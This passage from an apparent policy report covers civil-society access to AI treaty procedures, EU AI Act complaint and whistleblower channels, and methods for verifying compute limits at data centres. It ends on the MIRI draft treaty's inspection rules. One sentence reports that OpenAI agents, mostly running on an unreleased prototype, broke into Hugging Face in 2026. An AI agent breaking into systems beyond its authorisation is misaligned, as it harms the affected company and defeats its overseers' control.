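The labour mechanism is weaker evidence, because unions' access came with faster deadlines and trade penalties. The United States also had its own reasons to act, since American unions and members of Congress had long worried about competition from low-wage Mexican factories. A country that relied more on its neighbour's market might have ignored the same petitions.

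Letting people with a direct grievance start cases therefore seems to substantially increase the use of human rights and environmental procedures. The record is mixed on whether greater use improves compliance. The EU changed its state aid rules, but Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union, told the American Economic Liberties Project that the labour cases had not significantly changed conditions for Mexican workers as a whole.

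The conclusion is much harder to extend to security treaties. States have mostly let private parties start procedures where military secrets were not at stake, and the Aarhus Convention lets authorities withhold information if disclosing it would harm national defence or public security. Martins says officials already cite "security" and "competition" to refuse requests about the environmental effects of data centres, though she gives no figures. A government might accept public complaints about a data centre's water use but never accept them about the models trained there.

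Even with full standing, the public could not report every violation. People who live near State B's hidden building may notice its noise or power use, but they would not know that a company was training a model there above the treaty's limit. An engineer who worked there might know, but would probably need protection from State B before contacting a treaty body.

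## What access do civil society and affected people have under AI agreements?

Existing AI agreements do not let anyone outside government start an international investigation. They may still give people access to the negotiations, the treaty body, a complaint procedure or evidence, but having one does not guarantee the others. A campaign group might help write a treaty but have no way to enforce it, and a harmed patient might have the right to complain without the records she needs to prove her case.

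The Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force, and the EU's AI Act offer the most.

### Closed drafting

The Council of Europe set up a Committee on AI to negotiate the convention, and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry could attend its plenary meetings. But only the EU and states that might join the treaty could sit in the group that drafted the text. This was a change from the expert group that did the preparatory work for the treaty, where civil society observers had attended every meeting (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

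The United States had asked for closed drafting to keep countries' positions private, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Officials gave Hoxtell similar reasons, saying that they wanted to work quickly and speak candidly, and that positions had been leaking.

Euractiv's anonymous sources also claimed that the committee never formally agreed to the American proposal, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded an agreement in the minutes anyway. The official record in the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) treats the decision as properly taken in September 2022. It also shows that the committee amended the September minutes before adopting them, but not what changed. The committee upheld the decision in January 2023 after an open discussion, so the exclusion no longer depended on the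 disputed minutes.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked the committee in January to let them join the drafting group or at least watch it without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, replied that involving outsiders in treaty negotiations did not mean opening every discussion to them. He proposed a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers could suggest wording at the first, and they would receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, within days of the drafting session.

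This gave them less influence than it seemed to. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to comment, and often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. The drafting group's documents were classified, so organisations could not easily consult their own members. Other Council of Europe minutes record that the secretariat raised the classification from "restricted" to "confidential" after unspecified "recent incidents".

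In July 2023 observers protested again, in a statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group. They objected to their exclusion from formal and informal drafting meetings, which they said broke the committee's terms of reference. Hoxtell agrees that those terms required meaningful participation by civil society. The Council of Europe did let the observers send written comments before the informal meetings.

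The argument about candour has some merit, because governments may find it harder to offer a concession if campaigners at home will hear about it the same day. The request to watch without speaking did not fully address this concern, since silent observers could also leak. A promise of confidentiality might have addressed it better, but would have stopped observers from consulting their members.

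According to Hoxtell, civil society still helped secure the duty to assess AI's impact on human rights, and wording that national security activities must respect international law. It failed to get companies covered by default, but a seat in the drafting group would probably not have changed that. The American government refused to accept binding rules on companies partly because it lacked the domestic legal authority to impose them.

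Companies were also outside the drafting group. This disadvantaged them less, because they realised early that the treaty would require little of them. Their attendance at plenaries fell sharply after July 2023.

The number of participants can be a misleading guide to their influence. When the EU was drafting its voluntary code for general-purpose models, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* calls this reading superficial and argues that the process sidelined civil society. The campaign group has a clear position of its own, but it is right that many invited organisations may have less influence than a few companies with private meetings.

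### Hearings and complaints under the convention

Once the convention is in force, its Conference of the Parties may cooperate with outside organisations and hold public hearings "where appropriate". No organisation would have a right to demand a hearing, question a government or get an answer. The Conference could grant these rights in its rules of procedure. It could also invite organisations to submit their own reports alongside governments' reports, as UN human rights committees do, but a single party could block this.

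Hoxtell expects the first parties to set the precedent for how much governments disclose about their compliance. Fuller disclosure would help civil society check governments' claims but might discourage other states from joining.

The convention leaves individual complaints to national authorities. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out what parties must do under Article 14:

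- document relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights
- give that information to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected
- make sure it is detailed enough for people to contest a decision
- give them an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

Article 15 requires procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. Under the article, parties should also try to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human.

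Under the Council of Europe's (2024) commentary on the final treaty, each party decides which effects count as significant and when an AI system has "substantially informed" a decision. The second test determines whether a person must get enough information to contest the decision. A hospital could argue, for example, that its software only advised the nurse. Parties may also limit disclosure to protect public order or security. According to the commentary, a public interest organisation could bring a complaint in some situations, if national law allows it.

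If the national authority does nothing, the complainant has no further recourse under the convention. It has no equivalent of the Aarhus committee, which accepts complaints directly from the public. Adding one would probably take a separate protocol, since the drafters intended the ordinary amendment procedure mainly for minor changes.

People in Council of Europe member states who have tried the national courts can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights for violating the European Convention on Human Rights, which predates the AI treaty. Hoxtell notes that the court could consult the AI treaty's commentary when interpreting the treaty. The court could not hear the same complaint against Canada or Japan, which have signed the AI treaty but are not members of the Council of Europe.

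### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act is much more open, allowing anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. In *EU AI Act Decoded*, the law firm Steptoe reads this as requiring neither harm nor any particular standing, so a company could even use it against a competitor.

The complainant has little control over what follows. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 85*. It can obtain the developer's documentation, data sets and source code, and can impose penalties, as the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains. But Article 85 gives the complainant no right to a decision, to compensation, or to see what the authority finds.

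Some complaints go to the Commission's AI Office instead. It runs three channels of its own, each with different rules.

| Where to complain | Who can use it | What it covers | Can they stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | Anyone | Most AI systems | Depends on national procedure |
| AI Office complaints tool | Anyone | Systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with exceptions; AI in very large online platforms and search engines | No |
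| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Businesses that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The model developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | Breaches involving general-purpose models or systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |

Members of the public cannot use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers. These duties cover technical documentation, copyright and summaries of training data and, for the most advanced models, safety evaluations, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open only to businesses that have built something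 on the model they are complaining about.

A civil society group that believed a developer had skipped its safety evaluations would have no formal channel to report it. It could write to the AI Office, or try to interest the scientific panel that can issue alerts under Article 90. Article 88 also lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over models if the authority needs this for its own work. In each case, someone else would decide whether to take up the group's concern.

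Businesses that can complain may prefer not to. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a business that complains must give its name, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused developer can get access to it. A small company that relies on one developer's model has a lot to lose from accusing that developer. A government that fears retaliation for requesting a challenge inspection is in a similar position.

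Employees are better placed to know about a breach and, unlike businesses, can report it anonymously. The Commission launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI (2025), a group that works on AI whistleblowing and gave the AI Office limited input on the tool's policies, welcomed the tool as the first of its kind in the world.

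Legal protection against retaliation applied to reports under the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For about eight months before that, staff could use the tool but could not be sure the law would protect them if their employer identified them. People outside the EU may still have this problem. An engineer at a developer in State B could send an anonymous report to Brussels, but EU law would probably not get her job back if State B's courts refused to apply it.

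There appear to be no official figures yet on the use of any of these channels, but complaints to a related EU office suggest what might happen. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which handles complaints about EU institutions' use of personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor EDPS reports a sharp increase in complaints* links the rise to AI tools. Of the 2025 complaints, 133 were admissible, 23% more than the year before, so inadmissible complaints rose from roughly 450 to 2,600.

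This supports the worry that open procedures attract hopeless claims. But most of these complaints failed because they fell outside the office's remit, which suggests confusion more than abuse. Closing the procedure would also have shut out the 133 people with admissible complaints. Clearer directions on where to complain and a quick first check would deal with much of the problem, although the checks would still take staff time. The AI Act could easily produce the same confusion, since where a complaint should go may depend on who developed the model inside a product.

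### Security, defence and research

The convention's exemptions for national defence and national security can take away even the right to complain to a national authority.

The United States, which had asked for closed drafting, wanted the convention to cover national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials thought this would make it harder for governments that used AI to violate human rights to join. The EU insisted on an exemption. Its member states had just excluded national security from the AI Act, and did not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it. Civil society organisations opposed the exemption. The open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs* called on negotiators to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence.

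The exemption is narrower than it may look. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the treaty still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems to the extent that governments use them for purposes other than national security. Suppose facial recognition software wrongly identifies a man as a suspect. He should have the treaty's remedies if the police were using it to look for a burglar, but he might not if an intelligence service was using it to look for a spy. He might also never learn which of them used it.

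Governments have a good reason to keep some of this secret, since telling a complainant how an intelligence service chooses its targets could help the people it is watching. But the commentary also says that existing human rights law allows security measures to interfere with rights only where the law provides for them and they are necessary and proportionate. Courts apply that test case by case. The treaty could have done something similar, for instance by having a security-cleared body hear complaints in private, which would have protected the secrets without excluding the whole subject.

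The dispute over research was milder. Civil society wanted clear duties from the earliest stages of development, while officials feared stifling innovation and argued that the risks to rights arise when people use a system. This dispute led to the exemption for unreleased systems, which does not apply if testing them could interfere with human rights.

The incidents of 2026 weaken the officials' argument. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research prototype. Whether the treaty would cover a similar test depends on how broadly a party reads "interfere with human rights". A leak of patients' records would fairly clearly qualify, but it would be harder to argue that a break-in at a company that stores AI models does.

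### Source code and trade agreements

Trade agreements can also limit access to evidence. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from demanding the source code of foreign software as a condition of importing, selling or using it there. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in source code. Software companies want such clauses because a government could pass their code to local competitors or fail to keep it safe.

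An exception in the article lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve its code and hand it over for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

Supporters think the exception is enough, because it lets authorities get the code when they have a reason to look at it. Critics reply that regulators sometimes need to look before they know anything is wrong. The dispute depends largely on what "specific" means. If a regulator must already suspect a particular company, Canada could not require every foreign supplier of hospital software to submit its code for checking before sale. If a planned examination of one product counts as specific, the exception is much wider. The words "inspection" and "examination" favour the wider reading, since neither necessarily involves suspicion. No panel ruling appears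 to settle the question.

On either reading, people outside government, such as a university team or a patients' group, cannot use the exception. A government that made access to code for independent researchers a condition of sale might breach the article.

The clause may also matter less for AI than both sides assume. A modern model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. A regulator investigating a bad decision would often learn more from the model's weights, test results and records of how people used it. Article 19.16 mentions none of these, so a demand for them might fall outside the ban.

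In October 2023 the American government withdrew its support for a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to debate technology regulation at home. The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not override older clauses of this kind. Its commentary says parties may keep applying earlier trade agreements, as long as they respect the treaty's object and purpose. The United States and Canada have signed the treaty, so they would have to reconcile it with the older clauses if they ratified it.

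### The patient's complaint

Suppose that State A is in the EU, State B is not, and the patient whom the hospital's AI system ranked too low wants to know what happened. She first has to find out that AI was involved. Article 15 of the Council of Europe's treaty might not help if a nurse typed in her details, because she may never have dealt with the system herself. The AI Act has a stronger duty to inform people about high-risk systems, including those used for emergency patient triage, but the EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 at the earliest.

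If she does find out, Article 86 of the act entitles her to an explanation from the hospital. Under the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the hospital must explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The postponement leaves some doubt about how far she could rely on this right before the high-risk rules apply. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, doubts that Article 86 will add much in practice, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar right. Even a good explanation would cover only her own case. It might show that the software gave too little weight to her blood pressure, but not whether it made the same mistake with hundreds of other patients.

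She would next file a complaint, in most cases with State A's market surveillance authority. If the company developed both the system and the model inside it, the complaint might belong with the AI Office, unless one of several exceptions applies. PPC Land found that the AI Office's web page lists fewer exceptions than the law does, so she could follow the official instructions and still send her complaint to the wrong authority. The AI Office can forward it to the right one if she agrees.

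State A's authority could then ask the company for its test results and source code. It could not search the company's offices in State B, but it could restrict sales of the system in State A, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. If the two states had a trade agreement like the USMCA, its exception for specific investigations should cover this request, because the authority would be investigating one system after one reported injury.

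The investigation might find that the fault came from a general-purpose model the company had bought from another developer. Neither the patient nor the hospital, which only uses the finished system, could complain about that developer through the AI Office's channel. The company could, and might do so to shift the blame. If it preferred to protect its relationship with its supplier, the patient would depend on State A's authority to take the matter to the Commission.

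None of these complaints would get her money for her care. She would probably have to sue the hospital or the company for compensation, and ask the court to order them to disclose their records. If State A's courts gave her no effective remedy, she could take State A, but not the company, to the European Court of Human Rights.

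## What could inspectors establish at a data centre or AI laboratory?

If inspectors found that State B's hot building was full of AI chips, they would still have to work out whether those chips had trained a model above the treaty's compute limit. They could examine the chips directly, but a finished training run leaves only files, which State B controls.

Nobody has yet carried out an inspection under an AI treaty, so the evidence comes from studies of how one might work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart examine how to locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm that tests of a model are genuine. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares five families of agreement. The three studies are not entirely independent,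 because Scher and a contributor to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also worked on the Oxford report.

MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work still treats secure chips and trusted computing facilities as research problems, even though MIRI has a reason to present verification as achievable. MIRI, the American research institute that published the original, warns that advanced AI could kill everyone and wants an international agreement to prevent this.

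| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | How many AI chips are here, and are they the declared ones? | Entry to the building; a chip register | Usable now | Does not show what the chips did |
| Power and cooling records | Were the chips working, and how hard? | Meter readings, ideally for each server | Rough readings now; precise estimates need research | Different work can use similar power |
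| Workload logs | What does the operator claim the chips did? | The operator's records | Logging possible now; proof that logs are complete needs research | The operator writes the logs |
| Re-running samples | Did the declared training produce this model? | Code, data and saved copies of the model; computers both sides trust | Limited experiments | Cannot reveal undeclared work |
| Monitoring devices on chips or networks | What did the chips run, or send each other? | Installation and regular checks | Mostly in development | Both sides must trust the hardware |
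| Interviews and whistleblowers | Does anyone know of a violation? | Private contact with staff | Usable now | Depends on what staff know and will reveal |

### Counting chips

At a declared site, inspectors need to know how many chips there are and whether they are the same ones as at the last inspection. A register could list each chip's owner and a unique identifier. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains a secret digital key that could serve as the identifier, although researchers doubt that such keys are secure enough. Harack and colleagues also mention a much cheaper technique, sticking glitter to the equipment and photographing the pattern.

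Inspectors can't keep checking every chip, since Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors examine all the hardware in a data centre once, then return only to check repairs, respond to a challenge or take random samples.

Random sampling is good at detecting widespread cheating. If someone had altered 1% of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, but if only one chip had been altered, they would find it only 3% of the time.

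Inspectors also cannot fully examine a chip without destroying it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to map them all that leaves the chip usable. Inspectors could confirm that a chip looked and behaved like an H100, but they could not rule out that its maker had added something to it.

### Chips, time and compute

A chip count gives inspectors the first number they need to estimate how much training a site could have done:

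compute = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s do 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| H100 chips, at 40% utilisation | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
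|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

These times are rough estimates. A chip's top speed depends partly on how precisely it stores numbers, and one estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a speed almost twice as high, which would nearly halve the times. Utilisation can also range from below 1% to around 90%. If inspectors knew only that 10,000 chips had run for 2.9 days, the chips could have performed anywhere from 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

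Counting chips is therefore more useful for ruling out a violation at a small site than for proving one at a large site. Even at 100% utilisation, a site with 1,000 H100s could do only 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month, so it could not have broken a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by itself in that time.

The table also shows why an AI treaty could not simply copy the timetable for a chemical weapons challenge inspection, which allows up to 108 hours between when inspectors land and when they enter the building. In that time, 10,000 chips could do about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If State B started a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on those chips as the inspectors landed, the run would finish about 39 hours before they got inside. With 100,000 chips, State B could finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the same time.

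Shorter notice would only partly solve this. Even with 24 hours' notice, 100,000 chips could do 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before inspectors got in, and no notice period would let them observe a run that had already ended. Short notice would still help by leaving less time to move chips or delete files. But inspectors would rarely catch a training run in progress, so most AI inspections would be audits of past activity.

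Those audits would depend on preserved logs. A treaty could require operators to keep logs for longer than its slowest procedure takes, and forbid them from deleting anything once a state has asked for clarification or an inspection. If the treaty used the mine-ban timetable, which allows 59 days plus a meeting before inspectors arrive, operators would need to keep logs for at least three months. State A might also take weeks or months to become suspicious.

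### Workload logs and power records

A useful log would show which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long. Inspectors could add up the time spent on declared jobs and check whether the chips had enough left for a violation, a method researchers call compute accounting.

Suppose State B has a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 0.69 million chip-hours, or just under 10% of the total. State B would have to account for more than 90% of its chip-hours before inspectors could rule out such a run. If its logs explained only 85%, the remaining 15% would be enough for a run of 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, though the chips might instead have been idle or broken during those hours.

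A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would make the inspectors' job much easier. A run of that size would take 96% of the month's chip-hours, so State B could rule it out by proving that 5% were used for something else. Compute accounting works best when the limit is high relative to the site's computing capacity.

The operator could leave jobs out of its logs, so inspectors would want to check them against physical measurements such as power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines three ways to do this:

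- assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, and see whether they really needed all the hours the chips were active
- estimate the total number of operations from the power the chips used
- compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared jobs should produce.

Cooling records can help inspectors check electricity use, because the heat leaving a building should roughly match the electricity going in. However, the relationship between power and computing depends on the type of calculation, the chip's temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. An honest operator with inefficient software could also look guilty, because its chips would seem to have run for longer than its declared jobs required.

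Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can reliably identify computing jobs when a well-resourced government is trying to mislead inspectors. The readings would be more useful if inspectors could briefly see the code for some jobs and learn what readings those jobs produce.

They also suggest limiting what the chips can do. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could check that each group of, say, 128 chips had fast connections inside the group but only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code, and the method would require only minor changes to existing technology.

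### Re-running part of the training

Developers usually save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, during training. To check a declared training run, inspectors could pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and see whether the result nearly matches the later checkpoint. For a model already in use, they could rerun a random sample of users' requests and compare the new answers with the original ones.

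A fairly small cluster might be enough to repeat part of a training run. Repeating 1% of a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 100 H100s about three days at 40% utilisation. Repeating the same share of a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take the same chips a month, so inspectors would need more chips or a smaller sample.

When inspectors repeat a computation, even an honest operator's results may not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds fairly simple fixes for models that are answering requests. For training, inspectors might have to accept small differences. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but researchers have done few such tests.

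Inspectors can show that a declared job was real by re-running it, but they also need compute accounting to check that State B declared every job. They would have to re-run the job somewhere both sides trust, because State B would not hand its model to foreign inspectors to run elsewhere, and the inspectors would not trust State B's own computers.

### Monitoring devices

Some AI chips already have security features that could help inspectors. For example, a chip could sign a digital certificate stating which code and data it used to produce a model. These features are not yet secure enough to rely on against a government. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections made by large companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Many hardware flaws are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

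The alternative is to attach separate devices to the equipment. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors can check whether it matches the declared jobs. Manufacturers could build such devices for security instead of speed, and both governments could examine the design. But precise monitoring might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The most thorough taps would also require changes to the networking equipment next to the chips.

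Monitoring devices would help little at State B's hidden building, because inspectors can only install them at sites they know about. At an undeclared site, inspectors would have to rely on the chips, any records they found and the staff.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people whom inspectors could interview. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers may also know about a hidden data centre. Developers often rent computing from other companies, so an AI laboratory's offices may contain few chips, and inspectors who visit might mainly talk to people.

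*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how inspectors could protect whistleblowers. The treaty would require relevant employees to visit an office controlled by the inspectors at regular intervals. All visits would last equally long, so the length of a meeting would not identify a whistleblower. Each employee would read the parts of the employer's declaration that concerned their own work and could tell the inspectors in private if something was wrong. An engineer could notice that the declaration gave the wrong number of chips for her project even if she did not know about a secret training run.

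This approach needs no new technology, but it may fail if only a few carefully chosen people know about the violation. It could also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because there would be fewer human witnesses.

### What physical access can replace

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is true for locating chips, since inspectors and cameras can do much of what location-reporting chips would do. MIRI still thought in 2026 that such inspections could start almost immediately. Access is less helpful for finding out what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order", and say that most of their methods need years of research.

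Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but think five years of serious effort could make them verifiable. The two positions are closer than they seem, because verifying a cap on the number of chips takes much less evidence than verifying a cap on training.

The papers disagree more clearly about how soon new devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring hardware might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect one promising design to take up to two years to develop and test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no estimate and lists unsolved problems. Harack and colleagues also say the cost and timing of a full network-monitoring system are uncertain, so several months looks like a best case for a simple device.

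Researchers also disagree about how far inspectors can rely on information from staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats each as a possible independent check on a whole agreement, but describes its reliability as unclear. Harack and colleagues would not let a high-stakes agreement depend on either method, because a government could restrict access to witnesses or employ only loyal people. Their caution is sensible for a secret state project like State B's. Whistleblowers are probably a better safeguard at a commercial laboratory, where hundreds of people know about the work and can find jobs elsewhere.

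### Managed access for AI

Letting inspectors walk through a data centre poses relatively little risk to the inspected side. Harack and colleagues point out that a visitor using only their eyes and ears would learn about the building, the equipment and the cabling, which is what the inspectors came to check. The visitor could not see model weights by looking at a rack. The difficulty starts when inspectors need to examine what is on the computers.

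A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. While State B trains its model, its computers produce short digital fingerprints of the code, data and weights.
2. State B gives the inspectors the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the contents.
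3. If there is an inspection, State B loads the real files into the neutral data centre, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
4. The inspectors' tests run inside, and only a short result comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

The fingerprints would stop State B from secretly changing its records after an accusation. They would not prove that the records were accurate to begin with, so State B's own computers would also need trusted monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a smaller version of confidential testing with Anthropic, using the security features of existing chips.

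A "pass" or "fail" result protects secrets well but doesn't help an inspector much in following up something odd. Human inspectors could look at intermediate results, but they would remember what they saw. An AI system could examine the results instead, and the parties could then wipe its memory. But it would have to be more reliable than the model METR used to read OpenAI's transcripts.

Customer data is a separate problem, because hospitals and companies send private information to AI models. Some AI providers promise certain customers that they will not store their data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting large customers keep their own records, storing only a random sample, or deleting data after a short period, perhaps days. Deleting data after a few days would protect patients but destroy evidence long before a slow inspection began. A treaty could require training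 records to be kept for months, and customers' requests for only a few days unless a state had already asked for clarification. Inspectors would then have less evidence for checking a claim by State B that its chips had spent the previous month answering customers. Storing a month's data would add only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so cost is not a good reason to delete it early.

Military work is the hardest to protect. The simplest precaution is to keep AI data centres away from weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near that equipment. For chips that armed forces use, a register could record which state is responsible for each chip without giving its exact location. Harack and colleagues also want research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to a secret location. These measures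 would need preparation. Work on the equipment that INF inspectors used to check missiles without opening their canisters began years before the two governments signed the treaty.

### What a visit cannot settle

Inspectors cannot establish that a whole country is complying by visiting one site, because developers can spread a training run over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Inspectors would also struggle to prove that nobody had copied a model and taken it elsewhere.

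Inspectors might also be unable to establish who was responsible. If a customer had rented State B's chips for an illegal training run, the company that owned the building might not have known, and State B's government might not have known about either the customer or the company. Chips and power records would not show who was responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring companies and governments to report violations they discover, so that failing to report one would count against them.

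Most importantly, inspectors could not tell from a visit whether a model was dangerous. They could take it to the neutral data centre and test it, but the tests are immature. In 2026 MIRI still thought AI systems were improving faster than researchers could evaluate them. A model that failed to help design a weapon in a week of testing might succeed with better instructions or extra tools.

A compute limit avoids this problem by giving inspectors something they can measure, but compute is only a rough measure of danger. As developers find more efficient training methods, a model trained within the limit may be more capable than an older one that exceeded it. Inspectors could prove that State B exceeded the limit by 20% without learning whether its model could hurt anyone.

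## How would proposed AI treaties investigate, and would the procedures be used?

Inspectors can count the chips in State B's hidden building only if somebody has the power to send them there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025, sets out such a power article by article. The researchers offer the draft as an illustration, and acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Still, its voting rules and deadlines make it possible to work out what would happen if a state tried to use it.

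### The MIRI draft

The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared.

Most checks would take place at declared facilities and would not depend on an accusation. The treaty's secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, could keep inspectors, cameras and power meters there at all times. Anyone planning a run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The burden of proof would fall on operators, who would have to switch off a group of chips if the secretariat could not tell whether it was doing something forbidden.

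A suspicion about any other building would call for a challenge inspection. An Executive Council would decide whether to hold one, and at first it would have only two members, the United States and China. The procedure has five steps:

1. Any party requests an inspection, based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The secretariat's own analysis can also bring a case to the Council.
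2. The Council asks for more information, drops the matter or approves the inspection. Approval needs the agreement of every member.
3. The host country has 24 hours from the Council's decision to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. The team consists of inspectors whom both the host and the requesting party have approved. The secretariat keeps lists of them to avoid arguments on the day.
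5. The inspectors tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty.

No party would have to host more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The MIRI draft bases its inspection procedure on the chemical weapons treaty, but a single vote can stop an inspection, whereas the chemical weapons treaty requires a three-quarters majority. No rule in the draft prevents an accused Council member from casting that vote.

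The MIRI researchers think that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, and that a small council can respond faster. They may be right that neither power would sign a treaty that let smaller states force inspections of its data centres. But both joined the chemical weapons treaty, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless the executive council votes to stop it, although an American law lets the president refuse an inspection.

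No separate rule covers a host that refuses inspectors. Keeping them out would break the 24-hour rule, and the Council could then declare a violation, order extra monitoring, make the host give up its chips or call for sanctions. These decisions also need consensus, so the United States or China could block them to protect itself or an ally.

A party could use force without first going to the Executive Council. Article XII of the draft lets any party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. These actions must be proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, they should follow milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews them only afterwards.

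The United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a building in China, but could bomb it without that consent. The drafters state the threat of force openly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and they point out that states may defend themselves whatever a treaty says. The article gives examples of milder measures, but inspections are not among them. In 2018, three governments bombed suspected sites in Syria without requesting a challenge inspection, and the draft could encourage others to do the same. An amendment could require a party to request an inspection before using force, except in an emergency. This would give the accused state a strong reason to let inspectors in.

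### What happens to whistleblowers

The MIRI draft would give whistleblowers much stronger protection than existing AI rules do. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who report a violation in good faith, and their families. Parties could not sack them, prosecute them or stop them travelling, and a confidentiality agreement could not prevent a report. Every party would offer whistleblowers asylum and help them travel safely.

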